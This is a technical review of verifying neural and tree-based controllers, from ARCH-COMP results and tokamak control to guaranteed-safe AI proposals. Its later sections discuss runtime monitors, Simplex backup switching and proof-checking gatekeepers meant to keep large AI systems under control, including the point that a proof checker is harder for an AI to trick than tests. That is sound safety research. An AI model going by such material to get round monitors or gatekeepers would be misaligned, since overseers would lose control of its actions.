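The difficulty reappears when thresholds split the set of states being tracked. On the plant above, a leaf with command $u$ sends $x$ to $1.2x + u$, so an interval of states grows by 20 per cent per step until a threshold cuts it in two. The pieces then receive different commands and may be cut again. Thresholds cut boxes exactly, but a tool that uses zonotopes has to enclose each cut piece in a new zonotope, which adds states that were not in the piece.

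Bastani and colleagues distilled trees of under 1,000 nodes that matched their teachers' perfect scores. One tree played a toy version of Pong with five state variables. The team tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the tree never loses. The solver first found a counterexample, which the team fixed by making the paddle slightly longer, changing the plant rather than the policy. For a cart and pole, they used a linear approximation of the plant to prove that the pole stays up for ten steps.

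Ten steps is a very short time for this task. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked three VIPER trees and three trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. All six balanced the pole almost perfectly in ordinary tests and passed the ten-step check, but the tool could not verify any of them for 200 steps, and it verified one for only 27. Some of these results may reflect the tool's approximations, but the paper found real failures in two trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, a failure that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss.

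VESPA uses such failed proofs for further training. It traces each violation back several steps, to states from which the tree might still recover, and starts half of the new training runs there. Then it verifies the tree again.

On the cart and pole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 64 to at least 93. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, perhaps because the new training runs ended at step 200. The same procedure without the counterexamples reached at least 85 steps and a score of 477. The main limit was the number of pieces, which grew until the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. Padding mattered less, since in a typical step it widened a box by at most 0.02 per cent in each dimension. CORA verified a neural controller for 500 steps on ARCH-COMP's version of the cart and pole, with a reduced initial set. The tasks differ, but a tree is not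 always easier to verify than a neural network over a long horizon.

VESPA did better on a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. The average score rose from 84 to 92. Further training without counterexamples succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so most of the benefit came from the extra training.

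### Programs, formulas and smaller networks

A short formula is the easiest controller to verify, because a tool can substitute it directly into the plant's equations. The PID controllers that already run on tokamaks are such formulas. Learned programs have a weaker record, and Bastani and colleagues note that policies from an earlier program-synthesis method performed worse than neural networks even on the cart-pole task.

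People may be unable to read a policy that a tool can verify. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's decision, but nobody can work through a deep tree by hand.

Policies are most often distilled into small networks, and several ARCH-COMP controllers were made this way. The aircraft advisory networks don't always agree with the table they replaced, so a proof about the table would not have covered the networks.

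Engineers can also reduce a network's precision. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) includes networks with two- or three-bit weights in its comparison. On five simulated robots, these networks scored 3 to 32 per cent below an ordinary network's median score. The largest loss was on Hopper, where the low-precision network had only 16 hidden neurons. Kresse and Lampert compared scores but did not prove anything about safety.

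### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert's own design, the Differentiable Weightless Controller, has no weights. It compares each measurement with 63 fixed thresholds and records the results as bits, which then pass through two layers of small tables. Each table maps six input bits to one output bit, so it stores only 64 entries. The controller then counts the ones in each group of output bits and converts each count into a command.

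The standard version has 1,024 tables per layer, or about 16 kilobytes of entries. Kresse and Lampert train it by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, using approximate gradients because tables have none. This version matched an ordinary network on four of the five robots, including a humanoid with 376 inputs. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it scored 35 per cent lower, but a version with 16 times as many tables made up most of the difference.

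Kresse and Lampert compiled these controllers for a small programmable chip and calculated a delay of 20 to 30 nanoseconds, not counting the time to convert sensor readings and commands. The TCV controller, by comparison, has 50 microseconds to respond. However, the robots were simulated, and the delays come from the chip maker's design software.

For a verifier, the thresholds matter more than the speed. They divide the state space into cells, each with a constant command, like the leaves of a decision tree. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 63 thresholds on each of TCV's 92 measurements would give about $10^{166}$ cells. A tool needs to check only the cells the plant can reach, but noise on 92 sensors could spread the possible readings over a great many of them.

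### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Because each cell has its own command, engineers can change one cell without affecting the rest. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use this in a method called ReachECO:

1. Compute the reachable set forwards until some part of it violates the specification.
2. Try other commands in the cell that led to the violation.
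3. If none of them helps, go back one step and look for commands that keep the system safe for one step longer. A car that is too close to stop has to brake earlier.
4. Choose one command for each affected cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, staying close to the original policy.
5. Restart the analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

The result is a small circuit that recognises the repaired cells and corrects the command there. Any controller ReachECO returns comes with its proof. If no repair exists among the commands it tries, ReachECO returns "unknown".

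Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three systems. The first was a simplified distance-keeping car with two state variables, distance and relative speed. Before repair, five controllers crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of simulations. After repair, all five were proved never to crash from about 96 per cent of the states in which the cars are within 100 metres and closing in but a crash is still avoidable. Their average score rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Repairs took 2 seconds when ReachECO was given the states in which a crash is unavoidable, and 19 seconds when it wasn't but had full braking as its only alternative command. Retraining the controllers on their failures also led to a proof, but it changed the command in 97 per cent of states, compared with 8 per cent for ReachECO. The model allows braking at ten times the acceleration of gravity, so it differs considerably from a real car.

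Spacecraft docking is a more impressive case, because no ARCH-COMP tool has settled it. ReachECO verified three controllers for a larger initial set than the competition's, and followed the spacecraft until it docked, over more than 850 steps instead of 40. This took between 15 and 65 minutes. One controller needed no repair, one needed changes in five cells, and one, which had failed in 24 per cent of simulations, needed changes in 3,309 of roughly 700 million cells. The initial set includes the corner where the spacecraft starts within 7 millimetres per second of the speed limit, so that narrow margin doesn't rule out a proof. But the three controllers are new ones with similar scores, and the competition's own network remains unverified.

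The last system was a variant of the navigating robot. Its controller had no failures in 1,000 simulations, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and completed the proof. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the changes removed rare failures or only compensated for an overly conservative verifier.

All three systems have two or four state variables, and each needed its own method for bounding the plant. Long searches for safe alternatives also take a lot of computation.

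| Form | Size | Performance lost | Longest proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-trained network | 4,610 parameters | slower flight in a separate test | 30 steps, four state variables |
| Decision tree | under 1,000 nodes for VIPER | none, or 15 per cent after VESPA's training on the cart and pole | toy Pong for all time; valley car for 200 steps |
| Low-precision network | 16 hidden neurons or more | 3 to 32 per cent | none |
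| Lookup tables with repairs | 256 to 2,048 tables, plus up to about 6,400 for the repair | 1 to 3 per cent on docking | simplified car for all time; docking for over 850 steps |

None of these results involved a physical machine.

### Applying this to a tokamak

Most of the learned controllers that set coil voltages on tokamaks were trained directly with reinforcement learning. Subbotin and colleagues, for example, trained the DIII-D policies this way in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025). Among the fusion controllers described earlier, the inverse Grad-Shafranov network on TCV is the closest to distillation, but it imitates a physics program rather than a larger policy. It shows that a fast learned copy can work on a real plasma, at least with conventional controllers beneath it.

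A tree or lookup table would be an awkward replacement for the TCV policy. Even with only three voltage levels per coil, 19 coils have more than a billion combinations. A separate tree for each coil would avoid having to cover every combination, but each tree would still need steps fine enough to control an unstable plasma.

Set-based training looks more practical because only the network has to process sets. The simulator still receives a single command, so the TCV team could keep FGE as it is. The team would have to adapt the method to its training algorithm, and passing sets through 1,024 neurons would add computation, but probably much less than the plasma simulation already requires.

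The penalty could not be too strong, however. In the simplified model of the tallest plasma, the vertical error grows unless the command subtracts more than 0.15 times that error at each step. A network trained to respond too gently would be easy to bound but would lose control of the plasma.

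## How quickly is the gap closing?

The gap in scale has hardly closed since 2022, judging by results from the ARCH-COMP competition. In both 2022 and 2026, the largest network with a complete proof had about 20,800 parameters, the largest plant had 12 state variables and the longest horizon was 50 steps. The tools have become much faster at problems they could already solve, and a few papers outside the competition have gone further on single measures. Meanwhile, companies have put networks with billions of parameters on real robots.

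### ARCH-COMP from 2019 to 2026

The neural-control category began in 2019 with three tools and five benchmarks. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) write in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that each tool verified fewer than two of the benchmarks on average. The table shows later results, and its last column counts the problems that at least one sound tool verified or falsified.

| Year | Tools | Benchmarks | Organisers' success rate | Problems settled |
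|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| 2021 | 3 | 7 | 60% | – |
| 2022 | 4 | 10 | 75% | 19 of 20 |
| 2023 | 3 | 10 | 78% | 19 of 20 |
| 2024 | 5 | 12 | – | 21 of 23 |
| 2025 | 5 | 12 | – | 21 of 23 |
| 2026 | 4 | 12 | – | 21 of 23 |

Much of the improvement in 2022 came from two newcomers, CORA and POLAR. Both verified the quadrotor, which the other two tools, JuliaReach and NNV, could not (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*). Since then, sound tools have settled each problem in the first year it appeared or not at all. Spacecraft docking has now been open for five competitions, and the cart and pole for three.

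The only new proof in 2025 was CORA's for the conventionally trained navigation controller, which CROWN-Reach had already verified in 2024. CORA's 2024 attempt stopped after 8 seconds without a verdict. In 2025, CORA repeatedly split the initial set and completed the proof in 423 seconds.

The success rates count counterexamples as well as proofs. In 2023, CORA settled 19 of its 20 problems, nine of them by showing that the controller failed. The rates also depend on which tools take part. The sound tools other than immrax, which attempts only some of the benchmarks, settled 76 per cent of their problems in 2024, 77 per cent in 2025 and 81 per cent in 2026. The rate rose in 2026 only because NNV, which had settled 15 of 23 problems, did not take part.

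The organisers also changed three specifications in 2024, so results from before and after are not directly comparable. For the single pendulum, they lowered the largest starting angle from 1.2 to 1.175 radians, which changed the verdict from "falsified" to "verified". This made the problem harder for the tools, because they now had to prove the controller safe from every starting state instead of finding a single counterexample.

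### Faster proofs of the same results

Running times have improved much more than verdicts. The table gives the times in seconds for recurring problems. In 2022 the developers used their own computers, so the times are comparable only from 2023 onwards, when Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues introduced a shared server (*ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, 2023).

| Problem and tool | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
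|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, CORA | 3,942 | 358 | 215 | 30 | 33 |
| Quadrotor, CROWN-Reach | – | – | 3,465 | 3,485 | 3,466 |
| Cart with rotating weight, large network, JuliaReach | about 2,040 | 1,491 | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| Same cart, sigmoid network, NNV | no proof | 4,074 | 411 | 118 | – |
| Unicycle, JuliaReach | 93 | 61 | 37 | 16 | 7 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust", JuliaReach | – | – | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |
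| Rotating rigid body, JuliaReach | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

CORA's gain on the quadrotor began with a better method. In 2022 it bounded the network's first nonlinear layer with quadratic polynomials and the other layers with linear ones. In 2023 it chose automatically which neurons needed tighter bounds. Linear bounds on every neuron still weren't enough for a proof. The further twelvefold speed-up between 2023 and 2025 is harder to interpret because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that CORA's developers tuned its settings for every benchmark in 2025. A new controller wouldn't automatically benefit from that tuning.

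The changes in JuliaReach's run times also have several causes. On the cart's large network, it used the same 240 pieces every year. In 2023 it expanded the plant's motion to degree eight in time and degree three in the state. In 2024 it lowered those degrees to three and one and used a much looser error tolerance, and the run time fell from 25 minutes to three minutes. So the earlier settings were far more precise than the proof required.

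The largest speed-ups in 2026 came after JuliaReach's developers reworked their Taylor-model software, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code, according to Sasaki and colleagues. The size of the improvement depends on the starting year. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 in 2026, but it had been 25 minutes in 2024, so the improvement over two years was less than twofold. On the rotating body, JuliaReach is now seven times slower than in 2023.

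CROWN-Reach's quadrotor times differ by less than one per cent over three years, and it has always used the same 1,024 pieces, so the tool has probably changed little since it first entered.

### Larger initial sets

Some progress doesn't appear in the official verdicts. JuliaReach's verdict on the docking specification stayed "unknown" even as the tool proved the specification for much more of the initial set. In 2022 and 2023, it could do so only if each position started within a 2-metre range and each velocity within ±0.01 metres per second, which is about 1/250,000 of the full initial set by volume. From 2024 it covered the full range of positions and half the range of each velocity, or a quarter of the volume.

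CORA's partial proof for the cart and pole seems to have grown in the same way. In 2024, the sets CORA's developers plotted spanned only a few centimetres of track, and the run took 26 seconds. In 2025, the proof covered starting positions within 4 cm of the middle and took 241 seconds.

Both improvements then stopped. JuliaReach's docking set has stayed the same since 2024, and CORA's set for the cart and pole has stayed the same since 2025. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach has used the same tiny initial set in every competition since 2022.

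### Have the methods stalled, or the benchmarks?

The standstill is due in good part to the benchmarks. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23 problems when it first entered in 2024, so the score could rise by at most two after that. The benchmarks also can't test whether a tool could verify a controller as large as TCV's, because none has a network with more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. This has been true since at least 2021.

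In 2022, 2023 and 2024 the organisers wrote that they planned to add plants that switch abruptly between modes. In 2024 they also proposed a test on unseen benchmarks, without manual tuning. Instead they kept the 2024 suite for two more years, partly because some problems were still open. Sasaki and colleagues now call for larger networks, richer plants or more demanding specifications.

The suite also gives no credit for proofs that cover unlimited time, the kind that a controller running at 10,000 steps per second needs. In 2022 the organisers suggested that tools check whether a computed set fits inside an earlier one, which would extend a proof to every later step. No tool in that competition did this, and adding it wouldn't improve a team's results because every specification still ends after a fixed time.

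But the methods haven't improved, even though they had room to. The Docking benchmark has a linear plant with only four state variables, yet the reachable set CORA computes for it still grows too large to be useful.

The cart and pole provides better evidence because of GoTube, a tool that entered only in 2024. GoTube is a statistical method, so its results hold with a chosen level of confidence, which was 90 per cent in the competition. It doesn't pass an enlarged set from one step to the next, so padding can't build up. GoTube took 40 seconds to verify, at that confidence level, that the cart and pole met its specification from the full initial set. If that result is right, the controller meets the specification and the sound tools are failing because of their own approximations. On docking, even GoTube succeeded only with an initial set half as wide in every dimension.

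However, two unsolved problems are weak evidence about a whole field. So few teams take part that one team's absence can change the results. In 2022, POLAR verified the quadrotor in 647 seconds on a computer with 8 GB of memory, six times faster than CORA, but it didn't enter in any of the next four years.

### The gap to TCV in 2022 and 2026

Individual papers have gone beyond the competition. FABRIC verified a unicycle controller with 1,000 neurons, twice as many as the largest single network fully verified in the competition. DiffReach computed reachable sets for a simulated swarm with 72 state variables. The table uses such results where they exceed the competition's and compares them with the TCV controller of 2022. Other papers may contain larger examples, so the ratios may overstate the gap.

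| Measure | Largest by 2022 | Largest by 2026 | TCV controller | Ratio in 2022 | Ratio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 500 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters | 20,801 | 20,801 | 266,280 | 13 | 13 |
| Network inputs | 21 | 21 | 92 that vary | 4 | 4 |
| State variables | 12 | 12 with a full proof, 72 for reachable sets | about 100 in a reduced model | 8 | 8 or 1.4 |
| Control steps | 70 | 500, from a reduced initial set | 10,000 per second | 143 | 20 |

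The parameter row uses only the competition's networks because FABRIC's neuron count doesn't determine its parameter count. The unicycle controller's 1,000 neurons would give it about 7,000 parameters if they were all in one layer, but about 254,000, nearly as many as TCV's, if they were split evenly between two.

The gap has clearly narrowed in both neurons and control steps. The change in steps matters more, since the number of neurons was never the main obstacle. However, the 500-step proof is for a plant with four state variables. ReachECO's docking proofs covered more than 850 steps, but for controllers made of lookup tables that it could repair during the analysis. Certificates don't depend on the number of steps, but the systems had at most eight variables, and engineers trained their controllers for the purpose.

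The gap in state variables has narrowed only if the swarm is a fair comparison with the tokamak. The swarm's aircraft are only loosely linked, whereas every current in a tokamak influences the others. The DiffReach result also measures how tightly the tool can enclose the swarm's motion, which is less than proving that a controller already running on a machine meets a safety specification.

The gap in inputs hasn't narrowed at all. The figure of 21 is the number of laser distances that the 2019 racing car's network read. That network also had about 19,500 parameters, and the largest network verified in competition in 2026 has only seven per cent more.

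These records also come from different systems. Verifying a 1,000-neuron controller for a unicycle does not show that the same tool can verify a system with 1,000 neurons, 92 noisy inputs and 100 state variables together, and each of these makes the others harder to handle.

### Deployed controllers have moved too

The TCV controller's size is fixed, but engineers keep building new controllers, and those for fusion have mostly used smaller networks. The 2025 DIII-D shape controller has about twice as many parameters as the largest network verified in competition. Of the two 2026 EXL-50U controllers, the larger has about ten times as many parameters as that network, and the smaller has fewer than a tenth as many. The parameter gap has therefore narrowed for some new plasma controllers without any progress in verification.

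The gap has grown much wider on robots. The humanoid walking policy of 2024 has 67 times as many parameters as the largest network verified in competition. The balance network in *Helix 02*, from 2026, has about 480 times as many. The two networks of the original *Helix*, which also process camera images, have about 340,000 times as many.

How the gap is changing depends on the kind of controller, so a single rate would be misleading. For small policies that take a few dozen numbers as input, verification could catch up if tools can be made to handle longer runs and larger plants. For robots that act on images, the deployed networks are growing faster than the networks that can be verified.

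### Faster progress on certificates

Open-loop verification has more competing tools than closed-loop verification, with 13 at VNN-COMP in 2026 against four at ARCH-COMP. Better network verifiers directly help with checking certificates, because each check contains only one control step. Certification results can improve quickly. The certified volume for the quadrotor with a laser sensor grew about 150-fold between two methods published in 2024.

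Step-by-step reachability has gained less from the same advances, because a faster network verifier doesn't speed up the calculation of the plant's motion. ARCH-COMP has no benchmark that requires a certificate, so its results don't cover the area with the fastest recent progress.

### Verifiers written by AI

Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding agent, is the best reason to expect faster progress. It came second at VNN-COMP 2026, ahead of CORA, a tool first described in 2015, and matched α,β-CROWN on the Lyapunov certificates for a planar quadrotor.

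Those certificates concern a plant and its controller together, which means an AI-assisted team has already built a verifier that can check one kind of closed-loop guarantee about as well as the leading tool. The same approach could probably produce a competent reachability tool.

All four tools that entered ARCH-COMP in 2026 had also entered in 2025, and the notable speed-ups came from reworking existing software.

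VNN-COMP is probably an easier target for a coding agent than ARCH-COMP. It has thousands of problems in standard file formats, and a program can check any counterexample by running the network, so an agent can find out within minutes whether a change helped. ARCH-COMP has far fewer problems, and it provides its plants as code and its specifications in a plain text file. Sasaki and colleagues would like a common format for these problems, mainly to make it easier for new teams to enter. A common format would also make AI-assisted development easier, and would take little work compared with inventing a new method.

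Reachability tools also have more places where an error can go unnoticed. A mistake in the bounds on a differential equation could make every computed set slightly too small, so the tool would return more proofs and appear to perform better. Random simulations might never expose the mistake. Developers who rely on coding agents would need an independent check, such as a small program that confirms each step of the proof.

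### What faster tools would not fix

Suppose that AI makes reachability tools a thousand times faster without changing how they work. The benefit depends on how many coordinates the tool has to split. If it spends all the extra speed on more pieces of the present size, the initial set can become wider in each direction by a factor of

$$1000^{1/d},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For the six uncertain coordinates of the quadrotor, that is 3.2. For the 19 coil currents and the plasma current on TCV, it is 1.4, and for a model with 100 state variables it is 1.07. A long horizon is different, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but speed doesn't help there if the computed set has already exploded.

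Better methods could change this calculation, and AI may well help researchers find them. A way to compute tighter bounds on solutions of the plasma equations, or to find certificates for existing policies automatically, would help more than any speed-up of current software.

Some of the remaining work requires tokamak experiments, which faster verifiers won't shorten. Engineers can learn how a plasma departs from the simulator only by running those experiments.

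Engineers must also choose the ranges of starting states, noise and pressure that a proof should cover. If the ranges are too wide, the specification may be false, and a faster tool will find a counterexample sooner but can't produce a proof.

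## What does the gap imply for proposals for guaranteed-safe AI?

The gap is a strong reason to doubt any plan to prove that a large network will behave safely in the open world. Most advocates of guaranteed-safe AI instead propose to check the network's outputs, or to put a small verified system between the network and the machine. These designs avoid the problem of network size, but they still need a trustworthy model of the plant and a written specification, which are both hard to get even for a tokamak.

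### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't.

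Closed-loop verification already has these parts: the plant's equations, the property to prove and the reachability tool. Under the proposal, they should cover far more. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification, and the suggested applications include household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The last column of the table shows roughly where the ARCH-COMP quadrotor proof falls on their scales.

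| Part | Lowest level | Highest level | Quadrotor proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 5: the specification must hold in every possible world | 3: equations that experts can audit |
| Specification | 0: none | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 3: a limited property, written by hand |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to check | 9: a sound bound |

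A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high grade for the verifier isn't enough. At level 8, the tool may leave some cases unchecked but can calculate how many. The quadrotor's verifier easily meets that requirement, yet the world model has no wind and the specification restricts only the altitude.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run systems such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for releasing powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

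ARIA has since cut back the parts of the programme closest to neural control. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a second funding round for physical applications, but first-round projects will finish. One of these builds mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. Eight new projects share £22 million to produce proofs for security-critical software and hardware.

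ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change is not evidence that physical systems are unverifiable. But the programme will probably produce less evidence about physical systems as a result before it ends in 2027.

The revised plan is also cautious about neural controllers. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and she suggests learned certificates instead. For physical systems that run automatically, she describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee that covers all three together.

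### From small controllers to large AI systems

A sceptic can argue that verifying the most capable AI systems must be a very remote prospect, because no tool can yet verify the TCV controller, which has a few hundred thousand parameters and controls a plant that obeys known physics. The most capable AI systems are vastly larger and act through language and software on a world that nobody can write equations for.

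The argument is stronger without the parameter counts, because tools have checked far larger networks in isolation. Most of the difficulty on TCV comes from the plant, the long horizon, and the uncertainty in the starting state and sensors, all of which get worse in the open world.

Published critics use both versions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says the weights of even a network with only a few billion parameters are "just completely intractable to reason about". Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough.

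Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about the physical world can apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it", and at best over short periods. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers obtained a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly but had no proof about the physical landing.

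Dickson also thinks that advocates expect to "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound upper bound on the probability of harm. Martinez Suñe, now on ARIA's programme team, made the same correction in a reply to Dickson.

### Checking the output instead of the network

Ammann had answered these critics in an earlier essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that verifying large networks is intractable, but explains that the proposal doesn't require guarantees about them. The large network produces something smaller, such as a plan or a program, and a gatekeeper accepts it only if a proof shows that it meets the specification. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

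This works best for software, because verifying a program doesn't require any knowledge of the network that wrote it. There is also a precedent in a US defence research programme, where verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

The gain is smaller for physical machines. Checking a plan removes the network from the calculation but not the plant, and a fixed plan fails quickly if the plant is unstable. In the simplified model of the tallest TCV plasma, an uncorrected error grows by 15 per cent per control step, so the AI would have to propose new commands continually and the gatekeeper would have to check each one in microseconds.

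The AI could instead write a compact controller, and engineers could verify it before use. They would still face the closed-loop problem, but with a controller designed to make the proof easier. This helps a great deal in the certificate results, but those results cover only simulated plants with at most eight variables.

### A verified backup controller

The Simplex architecture reduces the amount that engineers have to prove. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which a high-performance controller runs the machine while a decision module monitors it. If the controller's commands might lead to danger, the module switches to a simpler backup controller, then switches back once the system is safe and stable. The high-performance controller can be a neural network of any size, because the safety argument doesn't rely on it.

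The argument relies on a recoverable region $R$, a set of states from which the backup provably brings the plant to safety without breaking the specification on the way. Let $F(x,u)$ be the state one control step after $x$ under the command $u$. The module can accept a command if

$$F(x,u) \in R \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ that the measurements allow.}$$

If the next state is in $R$, the backup can still take over from there. Engineers need to prove the long-term behaviour of the backup only, and the module checks just a step or two ahead. This is a good answer to Dickson's objection about short periods, because a series of short checks can protect a machine for as long as it runs.

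Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried this on a real wheeled robot that follows a path. The main controller was a learned one, trained to imitate demonstrations. The backup was a conventional path-following method called Regulated Pure Pursuit. Their model has two state variables, the robot's sideways distance from the path, $e_y$, and its heading error, $e_\theta$:

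$$e_y' = v \sin e_\theta, \qquad e_\theta' = \omega - \frac{v\,\kappa \cos e_\theta}{1 - \kappa e_y},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\omega$ is the turning rate and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the path.

They computed the recoverable region before the robot ran. First they found a core region in which nearby trajectories always move closer together, which guarantees that the backup settles onto the path. They then used Taylor models, as JuliaReach does, to find further states from which the backup brings the robot into the core. They repeated this for different ranges of the model's parameters, so the decision module could assemble a region suited to the robot's current situation.

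The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and the module protected it from the learned controller's mistakes. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of a control step. The learned controller ran on real hardware and its backup has a proof, but that proof covers two state variables and relies on a model in which the robot reaches the commanded speed and turning rate instantly.

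In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments that show how much the safety guarantee depends on the system being controlled. The first used a pendulum on a rotating arm, whose equations are simple enough for a Lyapunov function, so they could calculate the states from which the backup controller would succeed. The second used a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Writing equations that covered the dangerous situations the rover might meet was too difficult, so they set limits on quantities such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. Switching to the backup was useful in both experiments, but the rover's limits didn't come from a proof that the backup could always recover.

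### What remains to be proved about the switch

Delay is one of the main risks. Suppose the vertical error of the plasma follows

$$x_{k+1} = 1.15\,x_k + u_k, \qquad |u_k| \le U.$$

The backup can reduce the error only while $0.15\,|x|$ is less than $U$, so it can recover the plasma only from errors below about $6.7U$. If the learned controller can issue one more command before the backup takes over, that command can add up to $U$ to the error. The module must then switch before the error reaches $4.9U$, or 74 per cent of the recoverable range. Longer delays shrink the usable range quickly, whatever the value of $U$.

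| Worst-case commands before the backup takes over | Latest safe switching point, as a share of the recoverable range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | none |

Five bad commands can push even a perfectly centred plasma beyond recovery, which takes half a millisecond at TCV's control rate. The robot's module took up to 4.13 milliseconds, or 41 TCV control steps, so a tokamak would need a much faster module. Real coils respond gradually, which limits the damage from one bad command but also slows the backup.

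Engineers also have to show that switching back and forth is safe, because two controllers that are each stable can make a machine unstable when they alternate. One remedy is to require a minimum time between switches. The state estimate needs a guaranteed error bound too. If a laser beam bounces off a shiny wall, as it did with the racing car, the module may place the car well inside the recoverable region when the car is about to crash. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to the perception system, where the learned software and the safety software work together.

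For TCV, the hardest part would be finding $R$. A conventional backup controller might be a short formula, but proving that it works would still require guaranteed bounds on the plasma equations. If engineers could prove recovery only for plasmas close to one simple shape, the module would interrupt the learned policy whenever it steered the plasma toward a harder one. Shutting down isn't automatically safe either, since the early shutdown on TCV ended in a disruption.

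Simplex is therefore a practical way to use an unverified network where a good backup controller exists. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems "remains out of reach". Simplex is much less useful for an AI system that sends messages or publishes code, because a backup controller cannot take back a message that someone has read.

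### Probabilistic guarantees and AI-written proofs

A bound on the probability of failure can be easier to prove than absolute safety. One method uses a function $V$ that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the average value of $V$ after one step is never more than $c$ above its present value, then

$$P(\text{unsafe within } N \text{ steps}) \;\le\; V(x_0) + cN.$$

This is a probabilistic relative of the Lyapunov function. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme funds research on closely related certificates. The method could suit TCV because it averages over the Gaussian noise, so engineers wouldn't have to cut the noise off at an arbitrary limit. But a 1 per cent bound over 10,000 steps requires $c$ to be at most one in a million, even if $V$ starts at zero. The bound also depends on the noise model, which real sensor faults may not follow.

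AI may soon make the proofs much easier to produce. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson by citing experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI has since passed that level. Dalrymple points out that a small proof checker is harder for an AI to trick than a set of software tests, since a proof must cover every case.

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. The tokamak example supports this, since even an AI with much better proof methods couldn't deduce the next plasma's pressure and resistance from the equations.

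### Where the sceptics are right

Ammann replies that a world model needn't be exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Reachability tools work on the same principle and share the drawback that a range can be too wide for the specification to hold across all of it. Ammann's example of a good simplified model is a simulator used to train a table-tennis robot, which represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players, but the model had no certified error bound.

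Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For a 99 per cent guarantee over 10,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ can be no more than about one in a million. The formula is correct, but $\varepsilon$ has to come from experiments or expert judgement. The guarantee therefore still relies on testing, which the proposal was meant to reduce, and relevant tests may not exist for an AI system acting in new situations.

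They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That seems only partly right, because a capable AI may predict the world well without anyone being able to turn its predictions into a model with guaranteed error bounds. For example, a learned policy can control a plasma even though no tool can yet compute guaranteed bounds on the solutions to the plasma's equations.

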